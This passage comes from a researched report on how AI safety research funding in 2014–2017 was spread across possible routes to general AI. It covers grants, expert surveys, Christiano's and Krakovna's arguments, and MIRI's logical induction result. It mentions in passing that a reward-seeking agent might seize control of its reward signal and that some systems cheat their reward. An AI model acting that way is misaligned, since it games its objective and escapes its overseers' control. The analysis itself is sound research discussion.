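| Conferences and education | 4 | $0.45m | 7% |

The first five rows cover technical research and total $3.61 million. Formal agent theory received only 8 per cent of this, at a time when MIRI accounted for 70 per cent of the field's technical spending. The area received two awards, $250,000 to MIRI and $36,750 for software in which simple agents could reason about changing themselves.

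Robustness research was much better funded. Thomas Dietterich at Oregon State University received $200,000 for detecting anomalies and explaining an AI system's decisions, and Percy Liang at Stanford received $255,160 for predicting when a system will fail. The largest technical award, $342,727, went to Stuart Russell for value alignment. None of the 37 titles mentions reinforcement learning, so alignment research on it depended almost entirely on the companies.

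Two of the smaller awards were for unusual kinds of AI. Seth Herd at the University of Colorado received $98,400 to study whether the motivations of brain-like systems would stay stable. Bas Steunebrink at IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory, received $196,650 for work on machines that improve themselves through small, reversible changes, which they would test against experience instead of first proving them safe.

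FLI also gave Owen Cotton-Barratt $119,670 to model how to divide funding among kinds of safety work when nobody knows when the first human-level AI will arrive or how it will be designed. According to FLI's summary, the project would account for diminishing returns and produce recommendations for the AI safety community. At least one funder was therefore treating the field as a portfolio problem by 2015.

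It is hard to say how much of this money added new alignment research. A year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy had become more concerned that some applicants might relabel their existing work as safety research without changing it. It also thought that eight of the awards went to people in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, who would have been somewhat likely to pursue similar projects anyway. In the formula, rᵢ was above zero for part of the round.

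The 2015 shares depend on when the teams spent their awards. Farquhar assumed that they spent nothing in 2015, 37 per cent in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later, because grants take months to pass through a university's administration. But the Future of Life Institute spent $2.9 million in 2015, most of it on awards to the winning teams. If the teams used a tenth of their awards that year, MIRI's share of technical spending in 2015 would be 62 per cent rather than 70.

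### Grants promised in 2016 and 2017

Unlike spending, which reflects what researchers were doing in a given year, grants show what funders had decided to support next. In these two years, Open Philanthropy made seven large grants for AI safety or to organisations working on it, most of them after Farquhar's forecast.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | August 2016 | $5,555,550 over five years | Starting the center |
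| MIRI | 2016 | $500,000 for one year | General support |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30 million | General support |
| Stanford (Percy Liang) | May 2017 | $1,337,600 over four years | Robustness, verification and related topics |
| Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (MILA) | July 2017 | $2.4 million over four years | Safety research of the professors' choice |
| UC Berkeley (Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan) | October 2017 | $1,450,016 over four years | Robots with wrongly specified goals |
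| MIRI | 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | General support |

MIRI (2016) said the $500,000 was the largest grant it had received. Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more full-time researchers, but had strong reservations about the research. If MIRI had received and spent the extra $1 million in 2017, its share of the technical forecast would have been 46 per cent instead of 37. The second grant, of $3.75 million, was meant to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget.

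The CHAI grant lasted five years, according to both the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) and Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016). Some later accounts say two years. Over five years, the grant comes to about $1.1 million a year, roughly twice what Farquhar expected CHAI to spend in 2017.

Russell thought a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year, and eventually about $7 million a year. If CHAI had spent $1.5 million in 2017, assistance games would have had 24 per cent of technical spending instead of 11 per cent, and N would have been 3.7. But new centers take time to hire people. Open Philanthropy gave only a 50 per cent chance that after two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in the field.

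The three other university grants paid for small teams. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017) describes a plan for Liang to spend about a fifth of his research time on the project, with about three graduate students. Possible topics included hostile inputs and systems that recognise when they are uncertain. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* (2017) states that Levine and Dragan would each spend a fifth of their time on the project and have the help of four students.

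Yoshua Bengio, who led MILA, said that he could use $400,000 a year for safety research, and he received that amount. Two professors at McGill University received another $200,000 a year between them. Open Philanthropy's grant (*Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research*, 2017) let Bengio choose the projects, so nobody knew in advance which line of research it would support. Liang, Levine and Dragan could also change direction. This flexibility has some of the value of money held in reserve, though the researchers would probably have stayed within machine learning.

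The $30 million OpenAI grant was two-thirds of the $45 million in the table and more than twice what the whole AI safety field had spent from 2014 to 2016. If all of it and the Berkeley robotics grant count as deep reinforcement-learning safety, that line of research has 70 per cent of the money. Assistance games have 12 per cent, formal agent theory has 9 per cent, and the Montreal and Stanford grants together have 8 per cent. These shares give an N of 1.9.

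Without the OpenAI grant, the result is almost the opposite. Assistance games become the largest line of research, at 37 per cent, deep reinforcement-learning safety becomes the smallest, at 10 per cent, and N rises to 3.5.

The grant was for OpenAI as a whole, and most of its researchers were not working on safety. Farquhar estimates that OpenAI's safety work cost about $0.45 million in 2016, so $30 million would have paid for more than 60 years of it. If a tenth of the grant went to safety, each of the four groups has between 21 and 31 per cent of the money and N is 3.9, close to the maximum of 4. The grants can therefore look heavily concentrated or almost even, depending on how much of the OpenAI grant paid for alignment research.

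## What people expected general AI to be built from, and which possibilities had safety work

Most of the money for technical safety research between 2014 and 2017 went to formal agent theory or machine learning. Whether this was a good hedge depends on what else people thought general AI might be built from, and how likely they thought each possibility was.

### The candidates

By 2016 deep learning was the obvious candidate for building general AI. In this scenario, developers would train much larger networks, perhaps with a few new components, on much more data, and the networks would acquire general ability from the training.

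Older traditions in AI relied on explicit reasoning. A logic-based system stores facts and rules as statements and derives conclusions from them. A probabilistic reasoner gives each statement a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. A cognitive architecture is a fixed framework that connects separate modules for memory, perception, learning and choosing actions, usually modeled on human psychology. Researchers had built about 300 of these, including Soar and ACT-R, and roughly a hundred were still active.

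Two other paradigms start from the brain. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) separates neuromorphic AI, which borrows some features of the brain's design, from whole brain emulation, in which engineers scan one person's brain and run a model of it on a computer. Eth thought emulation was unlikely without probes small enough to study the inside of living synapses. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 summary of part of Bostrom's book, the technologies needed for emulation looked attainable by very roughly the middle of the century. But the physicist Richard Jones argued that emulation would require simulating the brain's molecules and was infeasible.

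Bostrom also considered rerunning evolution inside a computer. A reader of the summary calculated that this would take at least ten billion times more computing power than $500 billion could then buy, but also listed several shortcuts that might close much of the gap.

Drexler proposed that general AI might not be a single system. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a growing collection of AI services, each built for a limited task such as translating text or designing a part. One service develops new services, so the collection as a whole can learn to do anything, although no single service has broad goals of its own. A translation service might draw on deep knowledge of history and chemistry and still only translate text. FHI published the full account in 2019, but some of the work was available on request by August 2017.

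These categories overlap. Drexler's services could all be neural networks, because his model describes how developers organise AI rather than how they make it learn. How AI is organised still matters for safety, since a theory of how one powerful agent should reason may be of little help in making thousands of limited tools safe.

### What experts expected

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and 100 of the most-cited authors in AI. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied. They asked which approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and respondents could select as many as they liked.

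| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 48% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42% |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42% |
| Artificial neural networks | 40% |
| A method that is currently completely unknown | 33% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29% |
| Logic-based systems | 21% |
| Bayesian nets, a kind of probabilistic reasoner | 3% |

A funder could not use these figures as the probabilities in the formula. The average respondent ticked between four and five boxes, and an approach can contribute to general AI without being what it is built from. Müller and Bostrom included the question partly to get respondents thinking before they gave dates, and attached little importance to the particular options.

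Brain emulation was the only approach on which the groups differed significantly. None of the 29 most-cited authors who replied ticked it, compared with 46 per cent of the 72 people in the AGI conference group. That group supplied about 33 of the 49 votes for emulation, so the overall figure of 29 per cent comes mostly from people who attended two conferences in Oxford. A minority of leading authors may still have favoured emulation. If a tenth of them did, a random sample of 29 would miss them all about one time in twenty.

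The researchers also sent their questions early, between November 2012 and May 2013, just after deep learning's first major success in image recognition and before its successes in games. A funder in 2014 could reasonably have given the survey some weight, but by 2017 it added little to the much better evidence available about neural networks.

Seth Baum's 2017 survey found 45 projects trying to build AGI, most of them in universities or companies. The corporate projects were more likely to be doing something about safety. The survey counted a small academic project and DeepMind as one project each, so it is better evidence of how many approaches people were trying than of which was likely to succeed.

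Open Philanthropy put the chance of "transformative AI" by 2036 at 10 per cent or more (Karnofsky 2016, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). This means AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution, which a system could do while lacking many human abilities. Karnofsky, who ran the organisation, was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support the 10 per cent figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1 per cent.

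The reasoning behind the timing estimate was mostly about deep learning. Some people Karnofsky spoke to expected AI to advance through a very large number of specialised insights. Others thought a few widely applicable methods might be enough. Karnofsky considered both views compatible with the evidence, and thought there was a real possibility that deep learning plus one to three more breakthroughs of similar importance would produce transformative AI.

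Karnofsky relied heavily on three technical advisers: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He acknowledged that they were friends, early in their careers, and not a representative sample. All three co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that summer, as did Paul Christiano, whose argument for working on familiar methods appeared in November. Because the forecast, the research agenda and the argument came from one small circle, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent judgements would be.

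### The technical evidence, by date

Karnofsky's list of recent progress, with a few additions, gives a good idea of what a funder could have known and when.

- 2012: A deep network cut the error rate in the main image-recognition contest by 9.4 percentage points in one year, when about 3 was typical. The best error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 3.6 per cent in 2015, below the 5.1 per cent of a trained person.
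- 2013: DeepMind trained networks to play Atari video games from the images on the screen. By 2015 a single method reached human-like performance on many of these games without special adjustment for each one.
- October 2015 to March 2016: DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a professional Go player in eight games out of ten, and then beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best, in four out of five.
- April 2017: OpenAI found that a network trained only to predict text had learned to recognise whether a review was favourable.
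- June 2017: Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network design for processing sequences such as sentences. They tested it mainly on translation.

The Atari result was particularly relevant to general AI, because one method worked on many different tasks. Speech recognition also improved largely because of deep learning, with the error rate on a standard set of telephone conversations falling from about 24 per cent in 2011 to about 8 per cent in 2015.

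Investment had shifted too. Karnofsky listed several heavily funded laboratories founded since 2010, including OpenAI, whose backers had committed $1 billion. If several methods could lead to general AI, the one with the most people and money is more likely to get there first. Funders should therefore have become more confident in deep learning, even if AlphaGo hadn't impressed them.

Karnofsky noted that researchers had found it difficult to combine logical reasoning with deep learning. He also said that unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, might prove very hard and slow progress dramatically.

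### Christiano's case for prosaic AGI

On 19 November 2016 Christiano argued that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. He put its probability above 10 per cent. He wrote that over the previous 30 years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that required understanding how to think. He thought somebody forced in 1990 to describe how an AGI might work could easily have given these methods 10 to 20 per cent.

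A 10 per cent chance of prosaic AGI would not by itself justify making it the largest focus, so the case depends heavily on whether the work would transfer to other kinds of AI. Christiano expected any real AGI to use many of the same techniques as a prosaic one and to share some of its alignment problems. If prosaic AGI has a probability of 0.1, and work on it keeps 0.3 of its value when another kind of AI arrives instead, then with constant returns the work's expected value is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37 of what it would be if prosaic AGI were certain. Nearly three-quarters of that expected value comes from cases where another kind of AI arrives.

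Christiano suggested giving early arrival, meaning AI within 15 years, ten times the weight of later arrival. This strengthens the case, because he thought AI that arrived so soon was much more likely to be prosaic. For example, suppose early arrival has a 20 per cent chance, and prosaic AGI has a 40 per cent chance if AI comes early but only 10 per cent if it comes late. The overall probability of prosaic AGI is then 16 per cent. With the tenfold weight, it makes up 31 per cent of the funder's weighted total.

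Many people thought it was too soon to start because nobody knew the details of the future system. Christiano answered that if prosaic AGI needs no new ideas, researchers can already see roughly what they will have to align. He added a limit on how much they could gain by waiting to learn the details. Suppose the likeliest design has a 40 per cent chance, and work on one design is useless for all the others. An hour spent on the likeliest design is then worth 0.4 of an hour spent by somebody who already knows the answer. Knowing the design in advance would make the work at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as productive. In general, the limit is

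1 / (probability of the likeliest design)

A reader objected that a group of researchers would split its effort among several designs, and would gain most from knowing the design in advance if an unlikely one arrived. Christiano replied that the limit applied to the first unit of effort. He accepted that someone unlucky might achieve far less than they would have with the right information.

The reader's point makes a moderate difference. If three possible designs have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, Christiano's limit on the value of knowing in advance which one will be built is a factor of 2. If a whole field has logarithmic returns and divides its budget in those proportions, knowing the answer would help as much as having about 2.8 times the budget. But Christiano applied the limit to the details of prosaic AGI. It is much less reassuring across paradigms, because the most likely one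 might have a probability of only 0.1, and advance knowledge could then be worth a factor of ten.

Some researchers at MIRI had a more basic objection. They thought that aligning a prosaic AGI was probably infeasible, and that safety required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano thought nobody could be confident of this, because it means ruling out every possible solution. If the problem was infeasible, it was important to learn that early, since developers would need to coordinate to avoid building such systems. This is a good reason to investigate prosaic alignment, but someone who agreed with MIRI could accept it and still spend most of the money on other work.

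Other critics doubted the claim about transfer. They compared the research to making cars safe by studying horse-drawn carriages. Someone studying carriages might well have invented brakes and seat belts, which are also useful in cars, but would have had no reason to think about exhaust fumes. The comparison supports a transfer rate between 0 and 1. Christiano's argument also depends on a rate in that range, but neither side had a way to measure the rate.

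If general AI comes from methods that companies already sell, those companies will pay for some of the work of making their systems do what customers want, so money for less popular paradigms would be more likely to add something new. But Christiano expected competition to tempt developers to neglect safety, so companies might not pay for enough of that work.

The argument as a whole justified a large increase in work on machine learning in 2016, but it did not show that other work should be reduced to make room for it.

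### Could anyone have foreseen language models?

Christiano thought a superhuman prosaic AGI would most likely be a system trained by reinforcement learning, not a language model, because extending other methods beyond human performance would require new ideas. Evidence from games supported this view.

The best early sign that text prediction might matter came five months later. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) describes a network trained for a month on four graphics processors to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. A classifier that used the network's internal values then labelled sentences from a standard test as positive or negative with 91.8 per cent accuracy, against a previous best of 90.2. With 232 labelled examples, it matched the best earlier systems, which had used 6,920. One of the network's 4,096 units carried almost all the information about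 sentiment, although the network had been trained without sentiment labels.

The researchers were "very surprised". They believed that other large networks trained to predict the next step would behave similarly, and suggested trying bigger models and more varied text. A careful reader in 2017 could have concluded that unsupervised learning, which Karnofsky had listed as a possible obstacle, was starting to work.

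This was still far from general AI. The network did worse on long documents and on text unlike reviews, and OpenAI suspected that it had trouble retaining information across hundreds of characters. The transformer, published two months later, was a promising replacement because it could connect distant parts of a text directly. OpenAI combined text prediction with the transformer in its first GPT model in June 2018, after the cut-off. Before then, someone could have predicted that larger text predictors would be useful for processing language, but they had little reason to expect such models to write programs or follow instructions.

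One researcher, Dario Amodei, did expect great things from scale. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had held the same hypothesis since 2017 and had written it up as "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". But he said GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it, which would make the document at least six months too late for this report's pre-2018 cutoff. The document was also not specifically about language models, which he described as one of many things people were trying, along with robotics and game-playing.

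The later reaction suggests that such expectations were rare. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, GPT-2's abilities had surprised everyone, and GPT-3's continued gains from scale surprised most people, including the essay's author. This doesn't prove that nobody could have known, since people may have overlooked good evidence. But none of the forecasts above named text prediction as the likely basis of general AI, and Müller and Bostrom's list of approaches didn't include it.

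A funder at the end of 2017 might reasonably have given language models a 5 per cent chance of being the main route to general AI. Assuming logarithmic returns and no other work on the problem, that would have justified spending 5 per cent of the year's forecast technical budget on them, or about $280,000, roughly the cost of one safety researcher at a company. Even that much would have been unusual at the time. Given what people knew, the field can be criticised for having almost nobody working on language models, but not for failing to make them a priority.

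### Krakovna's map of assumptions

In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (August 2017), Viktoriya Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher and co-founder of FLI, sorted research by its assumptions, mainly about how similar future general AI would be to current systems. Researchers who expected it to be similar tended to run experiments on existing systems, while those who did not tended to work from first principles. Industry teams assumed more similarity than MIRI did, and opinions at FHI varied especially widely.

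Krakovna pointed out that people can find experiments on current systems useful without expecting general AI to resemble those systems. Someone who expects general AI to work quite differently might still test a current system to learn a general lesson about safety.

The other three axes concerned how to solve safety problems. The first was the level of abstraction. For human values, this ranged from writing down explicit ethical rules to designing a process for working out what people would want. The second was whether designers should define a concept such as "harm" directly or have the system learn it from data. The third was modularity, or how far a general AI would consist of separately built parts that could limit and check one another.

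Krakovna found several reasonable assumptions that few people were working on:

- Future AI would be moderately similar to current systems, instead of very similar or very different.
- It would use less popular algorithms for training agents, such as evolution strategies, which try many random variations of a network and favour the ones that score best.
- It would be modular. Drexler had done most of the work on this.
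- Some problems needed a different level of abstraction. Research on side effects needed more theory, while research on systems that cheat their reward needed more experiments.
- Some problems needed both direct definitions and learning from data.

On this view, a project is worthwhile if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions. Krakovna considered MIRI's controversial research useful because nobody else was exploring the same combination of assumptions. She also credited the FLI grants with adding variety, and suggested that funders might choose by lottery among proposals that passed a quality check.

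This test is good for finding gaps, but it doesn't show how much money each should get. In the formula, an uncovered assumption has a low Bⱼ, which raises the value of the first work on it. The funder still has to judge how probable the assumption is and whether the proposed research would help if it were true. MIRI's uniqueness was a reason to keep it going at some size, but doesn't settle whether it should have had 70 per cent of technical spending, as it did in 2015, or 10 per cent.

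### Which paradigms had safety work

Deep learning had by far the most varied coverage in 2017, with the company teams, several university groups and part of MIRI working on it, but the work concentrated on agents trained by reward. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues later observed in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* that safety research usually paired a problem with one paradigm, such as reinforcement learning. They also noted that most of this research assumed that an agent and its surroundings take turns, as in a board game, whereas people and robots have to act while the world keeps changing.

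Formal agent theory, which uses logic and probability to describe an ideal reasoner, indirectly covered logic-based and probabilistic reasoners. Its results would probably apply most easily to a machine that was also built on logic and probability. FLI's two awards for software verification also funded work that suited systems with explicit rules.

Cognitive architectures received very little safety work, although 42 per cent of Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought they might contribute most to general AI. The closest project was Steunebrink's FLI-funded work on self-improving machines. Developers of some architectures may have thought about safety themselves, but no separate group had a research programme on the safety of these architectures on the scale of MIRI's or the company teams' work.

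Brain-inspired AI was probably the most serious gap. Bostrom considered it the least safe of the three routes that Eth compared, because it would be messier than AI designed from scratch and would lack the compassion that an emulation would inherit from a human brain. Nearly the only technical work on it was Seth Herd's small FLI project on the motivations of brain-like systems. Under Farquhar's assumptions about when teams spent their awards, the project spent about $36,000 in 2016, less than 1 per cent of the field's technical spending.

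Researchers had analysed brain emulation strategically, but there was no real programme of technical work on aligning emulations. FHI published a roadmap to the technology in 2008, and the economist Robin Hanson wrote a book about a society of emulated workers. Eth argued that emulations would be fairly safe without much special work, since psychologists could screen them and an emulated brain would tolerate small errors. If that is right, the low spending did little harm, because there was less for safety research to fix.

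Eth wanted to make emulation arrive first, so that fast-thinking emulated people could then design other AI safely. Bostrom was more doubtful, because humanity would still face the dangerous transition to AI designed from scratch. He also worried that progress toward emulation would produce neuromorphic AI first. The formula treats each pⱼ as fixed, but a grant funding the neuroscience behind emulation could change it. Such a grant might have been a poor hedge if it made neuromorphic AI, the least safe paradigm, more likely.

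Few people besides Drexler, at FHI, worked on the safety of general AI built as a collection of services. Among the dangers specific to this model, Drexler mentions misuse by bad actors and services that together start to behave like an agent without anybody intending it. Much of the relevant safety work would concern how to limit and monitor many connected systems, which neither formal agent theory nor research on single reward-driven agents addressed directly. Drexler also proposed using news, fiction, law and other text to train models that predict what people would approve of, which would have been useful for other kinds of AI too.

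A third of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had selected a completely unknown method, so AI of a kind that nobody had described was a large part of what funders needed to hedge against. MIRI's theory was the main general-purpose hedge for this case, though some of the work on learning what people want might also have helped.

### Reasonable beliefs in 2014 and 2017

No survey from the period covered which paradigm would produce the first general AI, so the figures below are judgements about what a well-informed funder could have believed. Each cell gives a central estimate, with a plausible range in brackets. To keep the rows from overlapping, "collections of services" includes any case where general ability first comes from many limited systems, even if they are neural networks. The deep-learning row allows for a few new breakthroughs, so it is broader than prosaic AGI.

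| Source of the first general AI | End of 2014 | End of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning in a single system | 20% (10–35) | 40% (25–60) |
| Collections of services | 10% (5–20) | 15% (5–30) |
| Logic-based or probabilistic reasoners | 10% (5–20) | 5% (2–10) |
| Cognitive architectures | 10% (5–20) | 5% (2–10) |
| Brain-inspired systems | 15% (5–25) | 10% (5–20) |
| Whole brain emulation | 10% (2–20) | 5% (1–10) |
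| Something nobody had described | 25% (15–45) | 20% (10–35) |

The range for brain emulation in 2014 is wide because the most-cited authors and the AGI conference group disagreed about it. The estimate for deep learning doubles by 2017 because of results in Atari games, Go and speech recognition, and because investment grew. The estimate for an unknown approach falls only slightly, because success at games and perception did not show that the same methods could handle everything else.

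Applying the formula for the effective number of lines to the central probability estimates gives 6.1 effective paradigms in 2014 and 4.2 in 2017. A funder had good reason by then to concentrate more on deep learning, but 45 per cent of the probability was still on possibilities other than deep learning in a single system or collections of services.

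## Formal agent theory

Formal agent theory could hedge against uncertainty about which kind of AI would be built only if its results applied to many kinds. MIRI expected them to, but critics thought almost none would apply to the most likely kind.

### The problems MIRI chose

For MIRI's 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that researchers could make progress on immediately, that few others were already working on, whose answers mattered for alignment in particular, and that people could not safely leave for an AI system to solve later. They left out software verification, which they considered crucial, because a large community was already studying it.

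Most of the agenda covered four problems in "highly reliable agent designs". One was how to describe an agent that is part of the world it studies. In the best existing theory of an ideal learner, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, the learner receives a stream of ones and zeros. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the source of the stream, gives shorter programs more weight, and drops those that predict wrongly. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended this to AIXI, an ideal agent that also acts and earns rewards. In both theories, the learner is outside its environment. A real machine runs on hardware inside the world, so its hypotheses have to include worlds that contain the machine itself.

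Goals are also harder to define for such an agent. Suppose its task is to make as much diamond as possible, and it models the world as atoms. If it then learns that atoms consist of smaller particles, it needs a way to identify diamond in its new model. AIXI avoids this difficulty by pursuing a reward signal, but an agent that does this may get the most reward by seizing control of the signal.

Decision theory, the study of how to identify the best available action, was another of the four. A program might play the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets $5 and leaves the other with nothing. Under standard causal reasoning, the program should defect, because neither program can physically affect the other. But the two will always make the same choice, so a program that cooperates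 gets $3 and one that defects gets $1. If the opponent matches the program's choice only 98 per cent of the time, cooperating still earns $2.94 on average and defecting earns $1.08. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a general theory of such links between choices, which would require a way to reason about what would happen if a fixed program did something it does not in fact do.

A third problem was logical uncertainty, which an agent faces when it bets on a digit of pi that it has not calculated. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, that follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. The rules of probability therefore require the agent to be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

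The last problem was how an agent can trust a more capable successor. An agent that rewrites its own software cannot check everything the new version would do, because a version it could fully check would be no cleverer than itself. If the agent instead argues that its own reasoning is sound, and that a successor that reasons the same way must therefore be sound too, it runs into contradictions in formal logic, as results by Kurt Gödel and others in the 1930s show.

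Soares and Fallenstein thought that progress on both embedded agents and decision theory required a theory of logical uncertainty. MIRI's best-known result was on logical uncertainty.

### How logical induction works

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) described a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The method treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 per cent.

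Each day the reasoner publishes a list of prices. Meanwhile a slow, reliable process, such as a program that searches for proofs, adds to a list of established theorems. The aim is for the prices to become accurate well before the proofs arrive.

A trader is a program that tries to exploit mistakes in the prices by producing a set of buy and sell orders each day, based on the prices so far. It has to be efficient, meaning that its computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Without this limit, a trader could win by using a logical fact that the reasoner had no time to work out, and only a reasoner that had worked out every logical fact would be safe.

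Traders can profit without understanding the mathematics. If a statement costs 40 cents and its negation costs 50, a trader who buys both pays 90 cents and is certain to get a dollar back.

A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Let Tᵢ be its trades on day i, and let W be any way of labelling statements true or false that fits the theorems established by day n, according to the simple rules for "and", "or" and "not". The value of the trader's holdings is then

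W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ)

The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days n and all such labellings W, have a lower bound but no upper bound. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked less than $5 and gains 50 cents a day from then on.

A reasoner is a logical inductor if its prices satisfy the logical induction criterion, which is that no efficient trader exploits the market. The main theorem is that, for any proof process, some computer program produces such prices. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account, calls this a "partial solution".

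### Why the prices exist

The proof of the theorem is also a recipe for building a logical inductor. It begins with a list of all efficient traders. The program gives each trader a series of budgets and stops it from losing more than the budget, then combines all the trades into one large firm. Trader k with a budget of b dollars has the weight 2^(−k−b) in the firm. The most that the whole firm can lose is therefore

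Σₖ Σ_b b × 2^(−k−b) = 2 dollars

Each day the program finds prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, so the firm cannot make unlimited profits. If any single trader could, the firm would too, since the trader's weight is fixed and the others can lose only $2 between them. Therefore no individual trader can make unlimited profits.

To find such prices, Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to change smoothly with the price, so there is always some price at which the trader neither buys nor sells. Without this rule, no price would settle the market for a statement that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. Traders could all buy it below 50 cents, where it is true, and switch abruptly to selling at 50 or above, where it is false.

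### What it guarantees

Many properties of good reasoning follow from the criterion. Most of the proofs show that if the prices lacked a given property, some fairly simple trader could exploit them. For example, the price of every statement converges, because otherwise a trader could buy whenever the price was low and sell whenever it was high. In the limit, the prices obey the ordinary rules of probability.

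A logical inductor is guaranteed to learn some patterns of true statements much faster than the statements can be proved. Suppose a program can quickly write out a series of true statements, but proving the first takes a day, the second 10 days and the third 100, so that the twentieth would take 10¹⁹ days. A logical inductor eventually learns the pattern, and from then on gives the nth statement a probability close to 1 by day n. If the late digits of pi are as unpredictable as they look, it also learns to give each possible value of a late digit a probability of about 10 per cent.

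A logical inductor develops accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs, and in most cases trusts its future beliefs more than its current ones. This was progress toward a theory of trustworthy successors, although trusting one's own later beliefs is much easier than trusting a new machine that has its own plans.

Garrabrant and colleagues compared their method, logical induction, with 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. It has 12 of them. It can't have a thirteenth, because no computable method can combine that property with some of the others. It also lacks efficiency and the ability to choose which questions to think about. Whether it has the last two was unclear. One of these was giving sensible answers about impossible assumptions, which MIRI's decision theory needed in order to work out what would follow if a fixed program made a different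 choice. Logical induction advanced one part of the agenda a long way but didn't complete the parts that depended on it.

### Why nobody can use it at a useful scale

Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use" and called their running time "abysmal". Each day the program must simulate more traders and then search for prices that satisfy them all together. The hundredth trader on the list starts with less than one part in 10³⁰ of the total weight, so a pattern that only this trader can detect barely affects prices at first.

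Even with faster computers, a logical inductor's guarantees would describe only what happens eventually, and there is no general way to calculate how long that takes. A program that could calculate when the probability assigned to each provable statement must have risen close to 1 could also decide whether any given statement is provable, which no program can do. A user who stopped a logical inductor after a year would therefore not know whether its answers were any good yet.

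Garrabrant and colleagues compared their result with Solomonoff's theory, which nobody can run exactly either. They pointed out that machine learning now commonly uses a similar idea, which is to consult many experts and give more weight to the accurate ones. It is reasonable to hope that an impractical theory will lead to practical methods in this way. But engineers may have reached the same idea by other routes, so its popularity is weak evidence that Solomonoff's theory helped them.

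### The claim that the theory would help with any design

In a July 2015 essay for MIRI, Soares, its executive director, explained how the institute chose its problems. Researchers asked what they would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". Soares's example was a programmer with a computer the size of Jupiter who wants it to make as much diamond as possible. Nobody knew how to write that program even with unlimited computing power, which suggested that some basic ideas were missing. Soares argued that finding them would help people design safer AI software "regardless of their architecture", and acknowledged that this claim was controversial.

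The claim covered only AI that people write as new software. MIRI set brain emulation aside, partly because it expected someone to work out the brain's algorithms and use them in ordinary software before anyone emulated a brain. Soares accepted that the first superintelligent systems might not be human-designed software, and supported other people's work on those cases.

Soares argued mainly from history. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching the whole tree of possible moves. No computer could carry out that search, but later chess programs used the same concepts, and one beat the world champion nearly half a century afterwards. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church developed the theory of computation before electronic computers existed. Probability theory, including Bayes' rule for updating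 beliefs, is useful for many kinds of AI that have little else in common.

These cases show that a theory can transfer to machines its inventors never saw. But they are famous successes, and a fair estimate of how often theories transfer would have to include those that did not. The evidence from AI itself was mixed. AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, so a descendant of Shannon's idea remained in use after the field turned to neural networks. But deep networks for recognising images improved very quickly even though, as Soares noted, researchers lacked a theory of why they worked so well.

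The essay also gave a reason not to rely on testing alone. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillating electronic circuit. One of its designs worked as a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests in a simulation without radio waves would not have revealed this. MIRI expected much more capable systems to find stranger solutions, which is a strong argument for understanding how they work. It is a weaker argument for any particular theory, because close study of real networks might provide that understanding instead.

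### Reasoning inside and outside the black box

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, gave a more specific argument in early 2017. Taylor distinguished top-level reasoning, which a system's designers understand, from subsystem reasoning, which the system develops for itself and its designers do not understand. In AlphaGo, the search through possible moves is top-level reasoning, and whatever the trained network does to judge a position is subsystem reasoning.

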